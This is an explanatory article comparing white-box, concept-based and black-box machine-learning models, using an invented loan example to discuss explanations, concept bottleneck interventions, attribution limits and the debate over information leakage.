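# White-box, concept-based and black-box models compared: explanation quality, accuracy and the ways people can correct them

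## Three kinds of model and the ways a person can correct them

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past cases to predict something about new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay, which species of bird a photograph shows, or how badly arthritis has damaged a knee. Models differ in how much of that function a person can read. In a white-box model, such as a points table, a short list of rules or a small decision tree, a person can follow the whole computation. A black-box model, typically a deep neural network, is too complex for that, so people can learn how it reaches its predictions only through a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for the finished model. Concept-based models lie in between. One part, usually a neural network, turns the raw input into a few named concepts that people already use, and another part predicts from those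 concepts.

How much of a model a person can read also limits what she can correct. A bank clerk who disputes a refusal may want to fix that one decision or change the model so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. Researchers in interactive machine learning, who study how people shape models through repeated feedback, have built tools for both purposes and for all three classes of model, but the tools work very differently.

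### One loan, three models

In an invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She earns 35,000 a year, has held her job for three years, owes 20,000 and lives in a district where many earlier borrowers defaulted.

The bank's white-box model is a scorecard on four fields that a clerk has typed into a form:

score = 2 × (salary above 30,000) + 2 × (two years or more in the job) − 3 × (debts above 15,000) − 2 × (postcode in a high-default district)

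Each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the bank approves any score above zero. This applicant scores 2 + 2 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the bank refuses the application, and anyone can redo the sum by hand.

The scorecard is a simple generalised additive model, which has the form score(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d). The model passes each input through its own curve and adds up the results. The curves can take whatever shape fits the data, but since each depends on a single input, a person can plot them all and read off what every input contributes. In the scorecard, the curves are steps. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) attributes the readability of such models to parsimony, meaning the model has few components and each is simple to explain, and to simulatability, meaning a person can reproduce a prediction from the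 model's description. Both are matters of degree, so a linear model with hundreds of nonzero coefficients may be called white-box but is still hard to read.

The concept-based model starts from scans of the applicant's bank statements, so nobody has to fill in a form. A neural network estimates two concepts from the pages, "steady job" and "high debt". The concept head, the part that turns concepts into a decision, then computes

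score = 1 + 3 × (steady job) − 3 × (high debt)

and approves if the result is positive. With plain yes-or-no values there are four possible combinations. The score is 4 for a steady job without high debt, 1 for an applicant with both, 1 for an applicant with neither, and −2 for high debt without a steady job, which is the only combination that leads to a refusal. The head can also take probabilities, as it does at prediction time in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). With 0.2 for "steady job" and 0.9 for "high debt" the score would be 1 + 0.6 − 2.7 = −1.1.

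This design is a concept bottleneck model, the best-known kind of concept-based model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as y = f(g(x)), where g maps the raw input x to k concept values and the head f receives only those values. They revived an older idea for two tasks: grading arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and identifying birds using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Only the training cases need concept annotations.

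Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In an independent model, f learns from the true concept values and g learns separately. In a sequential model, g comes first and f then learns from whatever g predicts. A joint model learns both at once by minimising

label error of f(g(x)) + λ × concept error of g(x)

where a small λ lets g bend the concepts to suit the label, and as λ approaches 0 the result becomes an ordinary black-box network. The choice has a bearing on correction. An independent head has learned from true values, so a value that a person types in resembles its training data, whereas a sequential or joint head has adapted to the habits of g, errors included.

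Typing in such a value is a concept intervention: a person overwrites a predicted concept and the head recomputes the decision. This changes only a number inside the model. In a hypothetical example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Entering the true value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because the two go together. The intervention works only because of the bottleneck. If the bank had trained a network with two separate outputs, one for the concepts and one for the decision, the clerk's screen would look the same ("steady job: no; refused"), but overwriting the concept would not change the decision. If the decision drew on both the concepts and the raw pages, she could not change one concept in isolation, since the same information would still reach the decision from the pages.

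The family has grown since 2020. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists work that applies concepts to trained networks, uses language models to help generate and refine concepts, or builds heads from soft rules or decision trees.

The bank's black-box model is a single network f(x) on the same scans. It outputs a probability of repayment, say 0.35 for this applicant, and the bank refuses anyone below 0.5. A separate explainer then gives each part of the page an input attribution, a score for how much that part contributed. Integrated gradients, one widely used explainer, begins with a blank reference page x₀, moves in small steps towards the real page x, and adds up how strongly the output responds to input i along the way:

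attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Sankaran explains that the detour is needed because the network's output has often levelled off at the real input, so the gradient there is close to zero even for parts of the page that matter a great deal. Other explainers don't use gradients. LIME, for instance, runs the network on random variations of the input and fits a small, readable model to the outputs. In every case the explanation is separate from the model and may not match what the model computes. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this gap between explaining a model and having an interpretable one is a reason to avoid black boxes altogether when the stakes are high.

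### The same fault in each model

Suppose all three models rely on the postcode. The postcode is a shortcut because it correlates with default in the bank's records but is not a valid reason to refuse a particular person.

In the scorecard the clerk sees the −2 and deletes the term. The applicant's score rises to 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and she gets her loan, as will every later applicant in the same position. The bank can count beforehand how many past decisions the edit would reverse. If it refits the remaining weights, it has to check the result, because salary and district tend to go together and the salary term may absorb some of the postcode's effect.

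The fault is harder to see in the concept-based model. The address is at the top of every statement, and g has learned from the training data that people in this district rarely have steady jobs. For this applicant it outputs "steady job: no, high debt: yes", and the score is 1 + 0 − 3 = −2. The clerk finds three years of monthly salary payments in the statements and changes "steady job" to yes, and the head returns 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, an approval. She now knows that the model was wrong about the job, but not that the postcode caused the error. Her correction applies only to this case, so the applicant's neighbour will run into the same error next week. A lasting fix requires retraining g on corrected concept labels from the district. Deleting "steady job" from the head instead would reduce the score to 1 − 3 × (high debt), and the bank would refuse everyone with high debt.

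The fault is easier to correct if the postcode is itself a concept. If the designers had added "high-default district" with a weight of −2, the applicant's score with correct values would be 1 + 3 − 3 − 2 = −1, and setting that weight to zero would bring it back to 1. Sankaran recommends this step for a loan applicant's race. However, it removes only the direct effect. The predicted value of "steady job" may still contain information about the address, a problem researchers call leakage.

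With the black box, the clerk gets a picture of the page on which the address line lights up. She marks it as irrelevant, and then the network has to train again. Teso, Alkan, Stammer and Daly (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, describe two ways of turning her mark into training. A method named CAIPI makes several copies of the statement, puts random values in the marked place, keeps the label and adds the copies to the training data, so that the postcode stops being of use for the prediction. The alternative, known as "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

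classification error + λ × (relevance that the explainer assigns to the marked inputs)

Both belong to explanatory interactive learning, a loop in which the model presents a prediction and an explanation, and a person corrects either or both. Nobody can predict what the retrained network will decide about this applicant. The penalty also acts on the explainer's scores, so its effect on the network depends on how good those scores are.

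### Feedback channels and their reach

A feedback channel is a kind of correction that a person can give and the model can use. Besides using the channels in the loan example, people can point out bad training examples. A method called CINCER flags a suspicious incoming label for the user to check and shows her the earlier examples that made it look suspicious, so that she can relabel either. People can also edit a rule that only approximates a black box, for example by removing "Gender = male" from it. Software then applies the change as a patch on the model's output or generates artificial training cases that obey the edited rule. People can also give feedback in plain language. In a method called ALICE, an annotator describes in a sentence what distinguishes two classes, and a parser converts the sentence into rules, which the system uses to extend the model.

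| Correction | White-box | Concept-based | Black-box | Future cases it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label ("she repaid") | Refit the terms | Retrain the head, the concept network or both | Retrain | Hard to foresee |
| Parameter or rule | Edit in place, effect at once | Possible in the head only | Edit approximate rules, then patch the output or retrain | All that the term or rule covers |
| Attribution ("ignore the postcode") | Delete the term | Retrain the concept network with a penalty or altered copies | Retrain the whole network in the same way | All, if retraining removes the dependence |
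| Training example | Relabel or drop it, refit | Relabel or drop it, retrain | Relabel or drop it, retrain | Mostly cases that resemble it |
| Concept value | No counterpart except fixing a mistyped field | Overwrite it, the head recomputes at once | No direct way | One |
| Concept definition | Redefine a field by hand, refit | Relabel, add or drop a concept, retrain | No direct way | All in which the concept plays a part |
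| Head weight | Same as a parameter | Edit in place, effect at once | None that a person can read | All in which the concept is present |
| Plain language | A person translates it into an edit | A person or a parser translates it into an edit | A parser turns it into rules that extend the model | Depends on the translation |

Changing a weight can affect applicants the clerk did not have in mind. If the clerk wants to refuse a loan to one reckless borrower who has a steady job and changes the weight on "high debt" from −3 to −5, the score of every applicant with a steady job and high debt falls from 1 to −1. Overwriting a concept value for one applicant leaves other applicants' scores unchanged, but it does not fix the model.

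Most methods for making lasting changes to a model rely on retraining, which is slow. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the 2023 overview, tabulates 22 entries. Sixteen incorporate feedback by altering the training data or adding a term to the training loss, and only one lets the user set the model's parameters directly. All six entries that explain through concepts are among the sixteen. So none of the six makes a lasting change by overwriting a concept value, the quick correction for which concept bottleneck models are known.

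### The case for a middle way

The overview, by researchers in Trento, Dublin and Darmstadt, sorts this literature by people's goals. In learning, the model is trained from scratch, usually selects the queries people answer, and must tolerate imperfect answers. In editing, an expert inspects a trained model and changes it, and her feedback is considered reliable enough to constrain the model. Debugging starts with a faulty model, typically a black box, and uses explanations to find the fault and collect the correction.

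The explanations come in four types, which Teso and colleagues also illustrate with loans. An input attribution gives the relative importance of job, salary and age. An example attribution points to a similar application that the bank approved earlier. A rule might be "approve if salary is above 50k and age above 24". A concept attribution gives the weight of something more abstract, such as whether the applicant is a professional. Rules are meant to describe the whole model, while the other types explain one decision at a time. Editing methods therefore tend to use rules, while methods for learning from scratch work case by case.

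Their argument for concept-based models starts from the weaknesses of the alternatives. Input attributions can be extracted from any black box without retraining it or reducing its accuracy, but they may be unfaithful to the model, and they are imprecise even when faithful. If the highlighted pixels show a red sports car, a user can't tell whether the prediction depended on there being a car, on its being a sports car, or on its being red, and needs to know which to correct the model. White-box models avoid this problem, but they need inputs that already mean something to people, so they work poorly on pixels and raw text. A concept-based model uses a network to turn the raw input into concepts, then makes its prediction from them in a readable final step. If the prediction depends on the input only through the concepts, and people understand those concepts, then an explanation in terms of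 them is both faithful and intelligible.

Both conditions are hard to meet, and Teso and colleagues hedge the first by saying that, given the concepts, the prediction is "(roughly) independent" of the input. The design also moves the opaque part of the model without removing it. In the loan example, the postcode was inside g, where the clerk could not see it. A concept-based model can therefore fail in its concepts or in the way the head combines them, and the overview cites work by Bontempelli and colleagues proposing that users establish which is at fault before correcting anything. Teso and colleagues base their case for the middle way on its design. Experiments would have to show whether people correct such models better, and they found only a few works that had used concept explanations in an interactive setting.

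### Eight principles for interactive use

A yardstick for comparing the classes comes from research on user interfaces. In 2010 Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, in *Explanatory Debugging*, addressed the problem of ordinary users who must repair programs that a computer has learned from their behaviour. Their proposal was a two-way exchange: the system explains its predictions and the user explains corrections back. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, later worked out principles for the exchange. Their accepted manuscript has seven, and Teso and colleagues put an eighth, iteration, at the head of the list:

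1. Be iterative, so that people build up their understanding over many rounds.
2. Be sound. An explanation should not present the model as simpler than it is.
3. Be complete, leaving out nothing that plays an important part in the prediction.
4. Do not overwhelm the user.
5. Be actionable. People should be able to make the correction on the explanation itself.
6. Be reversible, because feedback can make a model worse.
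7. Always honour feedback, since people stop giving it once a system appears to disregard it.
8. Show the effect of each change, however small.

Soundness, completeness and restraint can conflict. Kulesza and colleagues note that explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree sacrifices soundness, while explaining a model with 10,000 features by its top ten sacrifices completeness. A short scorecard meets all three requirements because it has so little to explain. The concept-based loan model meets them for the head but leaves g unexplained. For the black box, the designer has to choose what to give up.

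The principles about correction are also easier to follow in models with parts that a person can edit. Restoring a deleted term or a concept value takes one click, while undoing a round of retraining requires a saved copy of the old model. An edited weight is certain to take effect, whereas a penalty during training only pushes the network in the desired direction. Even in simple models, honouring feedback takes care. EluciDebug, an email-sorting prototype that Kulesza and colleagues built and tested in a user study, uses a naive Bayes classifier, which judges a message by how often its words have occurred in each folder. Users drag a bar to make a word count for more, and the system translates this into extra, imaginary occurrences of the word. As real emails accumulate, the imaginary occurrences would form a shrinking share and the user's instruction would fade, so the system rescales them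 after each new label to keep the proportion constant. EluciDebug also has unlimited undo and marks every rise or fall in its confidence with a green or red arrow.

No general method satisfied all eight principles when Teso and colleagues surveyed the field, and the open problems they identified explain much of the shortfall. A user's reading of an explanation has to match its meaning in the model, and studies suggest that users sometimes trust a model too much from the start or lose trust merely from seeing its internal reasoning. Giving feedback can also be difficult, because marking pixels is laborious and a wrong explanation can do more damage than a wrong label. Teso and colleagues knew of no work on when a system should request an explanation rather than a label. There was also no reliable way to find a set of concepts that people understand and that suffices for the task, and any initial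 set will probably need additions. Evaluation was weak too, since many studies replaced people with simulated users, which are programs that supply corrections from stored answers.

Faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computes, underlies several of these problems. If an explanation is unfaithful, the fault a user sees may exist only in the explanation, and her correction is wasted. Faithful explanations of single decisions can also mislead when they cover only inputs that the model handles properly. Teso and colleagues consider some unfaithfulness inevitable, because a full account of a complex model would overwhelm the user and an exact one can take longer to compute than she will wait.

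## What can be proved about explanations and corrections

Some limits on what a person can learn from a model, or achieve by correcting it, can be proved mathematically for any data. The older results concern explanations, while the newer ones, the latest from October 2026, concern corrections to concepts.

### How hard an explanation is to compute

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how much computation it takes to answer standard questions about a prediction. It compares decision trees (and a slightly more general kind of diagram), linear models and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs.

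The bank's scorecard, 2 × salary + 2 × job − 3 × debts − 2 × postcode, illustrates the questions. The applicant has a 1 in all four fields and is refused with a score of −1. Changing one field is enough to reverse the refusal, since she would score 2 without the debts and 1 with another postcode. A clerk may also want to know which fields guarantee the refusal whatever the others contain. High debts and the postcode together guarantee it, because even with a good salary and a steady job the score is only −1. No single field guarantees it, so this pair is the smallest sufficient reason. The clerk may also fix some fields and count how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval. With a good salary and a steady job, three of the four combinations of debts and postcode lead to approval.

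With four fields, anyone can find these answers by trying every combination. But each added field doubles the number of combinations, so for large models it matters whether a faster method exists.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these fields alone guarantee the decision? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
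| What is the smallest set of fields that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other fields lead to approval? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means the running time grows only as a fixed power of the model's size. For all the other entries, every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones because they nest one search inside another. The computer has to search for a set of fields and, for each candidate set, check every way of filling in the remaining fields.

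In a linear model, each field affects the score separately, so a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the fields by how far each moves the score and taking the largest first. Counting is easy in a tree because each applicant reaches exactly one leaf, so the counts for the leaves can be added. The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find in a tree because the chosen fields have to rule out every leaf with the opposite decision, and many different sets of fields may do so. The path through a tree is a correct explanation but not always a short one. If a tree begins by asking about salary and then, on both branches, refuses everyone with high debts and the wrong postcode, the path lists salary as a ground for refusal although it made no difference, and a clerk who relies on the path may dispute the wrong field.

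Neural networks are never easier than the white-box models in this comparison, but neither white-box model is easier in every case. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can efficiently approximate the count for linear models, but can't do so for networks unless a widely held conjecture is false. These results all describe worst cases as models grow, so a scorecard with a hundred fields may still be practical, and some large networks may happen to be easy. The results explain why tools for explaining networks use approximations.

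### What input attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) answers part of that question. Its theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over some baseline. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

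The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models. It must include models whose outputs change differently near the case in question but which give the same output for that case and the same average output over the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The problem arises even with one input. Suppose the baseline is a salary of 20,000 and the applicant earns 35,000. The formula for integrated gradients then reduces to f(35,000) − f(20,000). In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 at 20,000 to 3 at 35,000 and 4 at 40,000. In another, it rises from 0 at 20,000 to 4 at 30,000, then falls to 3 at 35,000 and 2 at 40,000. Salary gets an attribution of +3 in both models. A pay rise to 40,000 would raise the applicant's score in the first model but lower it in the second, and she cannot tell from the attribution which model the bank is using.

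Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a limit on what people can infer from attributions. Someone uses the attributions to guess whether the model has a certain behaviour near this case, such as whether its output rises with salary. In the worst case, her success rate when the behaviour is present and her success rate when it is absent add up to no more than 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The result applies to several practical tasks, including detecting shortcuts and advising a refused applicant on what to change.

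In correction by attribution, training penalises the relevance of inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. But a complete and linear explainer can give salary an attribution of zero even though the score depends on it, for example when the score is 0 at a salary of 20,000, 5 at 28,000 and 0 again at 35,000. A penalty that drives the attribution to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped using the input.

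The theorem shows that attributions can fail, but not how often they fail in networks that people train in practice. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and by definition gives the direction of change for a very small step. In a linear model, the attribution of an input is its weight times its difference from the baseline, so one can recover the sign of the weight from the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. For example, the clerk can enter a salary of 40,000 to find out whether it would help.

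### Where white-box models mislead

A person who can see every weight of a model still has to interpret them, and it is easy to go wrong when inputs are correlated. Suppose that in the bank's records everyone outside the high-default district earned above 30,000 and nobody inside it did. The variable s is 1 for a good salary and d is 1 for living in the district, and each is 0 otherwise. For these two inputs, the following scorecards all give past borrowers 2 points if they lived outside the district and −2 if they lived inside it. Unlike any past borrower, the applicant has a good salary and lives in the district. Her job and debts add 2 − 3 = −1 on each scorecard.

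| Salary and district terms | Apparent meaning of the district | Applicant's total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s − 2d | Counts against her | −1 | Refuse |
| 4s − 2 | Irrelevant | 1 | Approve |
| 2 − 4d | Counts heavily against her | −3 | Refuse |
| 6s + 2d − 4 | Counts in her favour | 3 | Approve |

No amount of data following the same pattern could distinguish between them. Real correlations are rarely perfect, but when they are strong, a few unusual borrowers can determine the weights and even their signs. Each weight correctly describes what the scorecard computes, but it is a poor guide to how the district relates to repayment and to what an edit achieves. If the clerk deletes the district and refits the scorecard, she gets 4s − 2, in which salary also contributes what the district used to contribute to every past borrower's score.

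Size causes a different problem. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves. One decision takes ten steps to follow, but nobody can survey the whole tree. Some simple rules require far larger trees. Suppose a scorecard gives one point for each yes in 21 yes-or-no fields and approves applicants with at least 11 points. An equivalent tree can approve an applicant only after finding 11 yeses, so each of the 352,716 combinations of exactly 11 yeses needs its own leaf. By the same argument, refusals need another 352,716 leaves, one for each combination of exactly 11 noes. A rule that fits in one sentence therefore needs a tree with more than 700,000 leaves. A model's readability depends on whether its form suits the task as well as on its type.

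### Training schemes and missing concepts

In a concept-based model, these limits apply separately to the two parts. The head can be as readable as a scorecard, while the concept network g is subject to everything proved about neural networks. The effect of a correction depends on how the two parts were trained together. Of Koh and colleagues' three training schemes, only the joint one lets the labels influence the concept network, and that influence grows as the weight λ on the concept error shrinks. In sequential training, g is trained without the labels, but it produces graded values such as 0.7, which may correlate with facts other than the concept. The head learns from those values and can use the correlation. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones.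 Combining an independent head with concept values rounded to 0 or 1 rules out leakage by construction, and the paper calls such models "hard".

A hard model can predict only as well as its concepts allow. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues call a concept set incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the condition means that someone who knows the true value of every concept (C) would still be unsure of the label (Y).

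Suppose a bank's model has "steady job" as its only concept. Half of all applicants have a steady job, half of those own property, and applicants repay exactly when they have both. An applicant without a steady job will not repay, so there is no uncertainty about the outcome. An applicant with one repays with probability ½, which is one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty about repayment Y given the concept C is therefore H(Y | C) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits.

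This uncertainty has two possible sources, since H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | X, C). The first term is what the raw input X could still reveal about the label once the concepts are known. In this example, that is information about property, which appears in the bank statements as home insurance payments. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the input is also known, for example about a job loss next year. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines completeness by the first term alone, which is more useful in practice because no model can reduce the second. Under either definition, he considers incomplete concept sets the normal case, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list all the relevant concepts in advance.

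### How leakage arises

A jointly trained network can compensate for a missing concept by encoding it in the value of another concept. In the bank example with a single concept, suppose g outputs 0.95 for a steady job with property, 0.70 for a steady job without property and 0.05 for no steady job, and the head approves anything above 0.8. Every decision is then correct, and if values above 0.5 count as "yes", so is every concept prediction. But an output of 0.70 now means "steady job, no property", and the concept's label doesn't include property.

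A clerk reviews an applicant whom the bank refused after the model scored "steady job" at 0.70. She finds three years of salary payments, so she confirms the concept by setting it to 1. The head now approves the applicant, who owns no property and defaults. By entering a true value, the clerk made a correct decision wrong. If she did the same for everyone with a steady job, the error rate would rise from zero to 25%. An independently trained head would also have a 25% error rate, because it can't tell property owners from others, but confirming a concept would never make it worse.

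The training objective favours such values. If error is measured by cross-entropy, the usual choice, lowering the output from 0.95 to 0.70 for a quarter of applicants raises the average concept error by about 0.08, while the label error can fall by up to 0.35. The change can therefore lower the total loss for any λ below about 4.5. Even a larger λ doesn't prevent leakage, because a steeper head could distinguish 0.95 from 0.94 with almost no increase in concept error. Similarly, in experiments by Parisini and colleagues, leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and beyond a certain point training began to fail.

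They distinguish concepts-task leakage, in which a predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does, from interconcept leakage, in which it carries too much about other concepts. Each has a score:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ)))

Here cᵢ is the true value of a concept and ĉᵢ is the predicted value. In the property example, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The concept's true value gives 0.31 bits of information about the label and its predicted value gives all 0.81, so the CTL score is 0.50 / 0.81 = 0.62. The example has only one concept, so it has no ICL score.

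Leakage can be entirely invisible in accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both had perfect concept and task accuracy on 3dshapes, a set of synthetic images. When the researchers replaced all predicted concepts with the true values, one model remained as accurate as a head trained on true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight settings, the correlation between the CTL score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is informative but does not reliably predict the shortfall for any one model.

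They used these scores to trace leakage to several causes besides a low λ. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Overly expressive concept values, such as unbounded scores or vectors for a yes-or-no concept, allowed more of it. A head that was too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the concept values then absorbed the interactions that a linear head couldn't represent. This last finding is awkward for the whole design, because designers choose linear heads to make the model easier to read.

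### The case against leakage

Critics make two charges, the first being that leakage deprives concepts of their meaning. Parisini and colleagues call a concept bottleneck model interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely to the values of meaningful concepts. They imagine a model that uses a local biopsy to predict concepts such as tumour grade, then recommends cancer treatment based on those concepts. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor can't supervise reasoning that relies on an unlabelled fact, and if she corrects the grade, she may erase the information about spread.

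In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the parts of a bird photograph that several concepts depend on. The scores for some of those concepts rose when they should have fallen, and two of the four concepts displayed were wrong, yet the model still named the species correctly. One photograph can't establish how common this is, but it shows why a correct label is weak evidence that the concepts behind it are sound.

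The other charge concerns intervention. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that standard training requires each internal value to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information, in principle even the entire input. To work out the effect of setting a concept to "yes", one would need to know which internal values go with "yes", but the model only defines how to get from an internal value to a concept. Practitioners therefore invert the function that converts the unbounded internal score into a probability. For a definite yes or no the inverse is infinite, so they substitute the 95th or 5th percentile of the observed scores. Almudévar and colleagues object that this violates Bayes' rule because it ignores how common each internal value is. If the head takes probabilities, a person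 can enter 0 or 1 and avoid the infinite values, but the property example shows that leakage can spoil that correction too.

They also withheld some known facts about the images from the concept set and measured how much a model's internal values reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the true concepts revealed. On Shapes3D, another set of synthetic images, the reduction was 45.5% for an ordinary network and 18.1% for a concept bottleneck model. On bird photographs it was 3.8% for both, so the bottleneck kept out no measurable extra information there. On Shapes3D, the bottleneck model also retained information that was useless for the task, reducing uncertainty about the orientation of the scene by 20.6%.

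To remove leakage, Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that makes each internal value predictable from its own concept. At full strength it removed all the measured leakage on Shapes3D, but task accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. On birds, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. They argue that nobody should regret this loss, since the lost accuracy came from information outside the concepts. But on Shapes3D their weakest penalty cut the measured leakage to 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%, so even a small leak can contribute a great deal to accuracy.

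### The defence of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the same loss of accuracy and draws the opposite conclusion. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and he takes it that few people would accept that in return for a cleaner explanation. He therefore asks under what conditions leakage does no damage. He imagines each concept representation split into a part that stands for the concept, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual R that the intervention leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

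- Sufficiency, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything in the input that the concepts omit and the label requires.
- Localisation. The part standing for concept i contributes as much information about the label, given the other representations and its own residual, as the true concept contributes given the other true concepts.

The 0.70 in the property example fails this test because it encodes both job and property, so overwriting it to confirm the job also erases the property information. A harmless version would have one number for "steady job" and an unnamed one that happens to track property, and the head would approve only if both were high. Confirming the job would then leave the property information intact. Researchers call a model with extra unnamed values like this a hybrid concept bottleneck model.

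To achieve sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the label error after every predicted concept has been replaced with its true value. In his proof, the head receives C and R once all true concepts are entered, so the lowest cross-entropy it can reach is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Since H(Y | C) is fixed by the data, reducing the error means raising I(Y; R | C), which can't exceed I(Y; X | C) because R is computed from X. The proof assumes that the head is sufficiently flexible and that interventions are already localised. He hypothesises that localisation arises because neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and keeping each concept in its own place is simpler than storing it twice. In an experiment that supports this, he trained a network without any concept error, using only the new term on 22 chosen internal values. The values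 came to track their concepts with an average AUC of about 81%, where chance would give 50%.

He then addresses the objection about meaning. On an incomplete version of the bird task with 22 concepts, he trained a hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed values. It reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained model without leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. He also compared the five largest weights that each head used for each species. On average 4.31 of the five matched, almost as many as between two independent models with different random starts (4.45). Without the new training term, only 2.01 matched. He argues that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the hybrid model should too.

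The five largest weights are only part of the computation. Hundreds of smaller weights can together outweigh them, and most of the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from information that the named concepts don't provide. By Parisini and colleagues' definition the hybrid model isn't interpretable, because nobody can trace its output to named concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain an incomplete task either, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is more useful than one from an inaccurate model. Whether the hybrid model's explanation is good enough depends on what a person needs it for. It serves a clerk who wants to check that "steady job" raises the score, but not an applicant who wants to contest her refusal, if the number that decided it has no name.

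His claim about intervention is more modest. He states that benign leakage alone cannot make a model respond well to corrections, because the response also depends on how the head uses the values. He regards this leakage as necessary, and a suitably trained head can make use of it.

### A true correction that does harm

In October 2026 Verghese and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga among them, proved how far the two conditions fall short. They first define the harm. Let S be the set of concepts that a person corrects, and let R_S be the model's average error after the predicted values in S have been replaced with the true ones, while the other concepts and the residual stay as they were. The intervention harm is

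η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_∅ is the average error without any correction. A positive value means that true corrections made the model worse on average. If S contains only some of the concepts, the harm is partial, and if it contains all of them, it is endpoint harm. In the property example, correcting the only concept raises the error rate from 0 to 25%, so the endpoint harm is 0.25.

Their theorem states that for any bound M, however large, and any tolerance ε, however small, there is a model in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency is off by less than ε, and the harm exceeds M. The proof constructs one, and the loan example can give its symbols a meaning. Let C be "steady job" and U "owns property", two independent coin tosses, and let the bank's profit be Y = C + 10U. The network predicts the job wrongly with probability p = 0.01. Its residual Z doesn't record property directly.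 It is 1 if the predicted job value and the property value differ and 0 if they agree. The head can therefore recover property by comparing the two numbers it receives, and it computes

profit = job value + 10 × (1 if the job value and Z differ, otherwise 0)

Suppose an applicant with a job and property brings a profit of 11, but the network wrongly predicts "no job". The predicted job value (0) differs from the property value (1), so Z = 1. From job = 0 and Z = 1, the head correctly infers property and predicts 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by 1. If the clerk then corrects the job to 1, Z stays at 1. The head now wrongly infers that there is no property and predicts 1, which is off by 10.

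True corrections alone raise the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. With a weight of b in place of 10, the harm is (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases. Localisation holds exactly because it compares amounts of information without regard to content. The true job value provides one bit about the profit. Given Z, the predicted job value also provides one bit, but that bit shows whether the applicant owns property.

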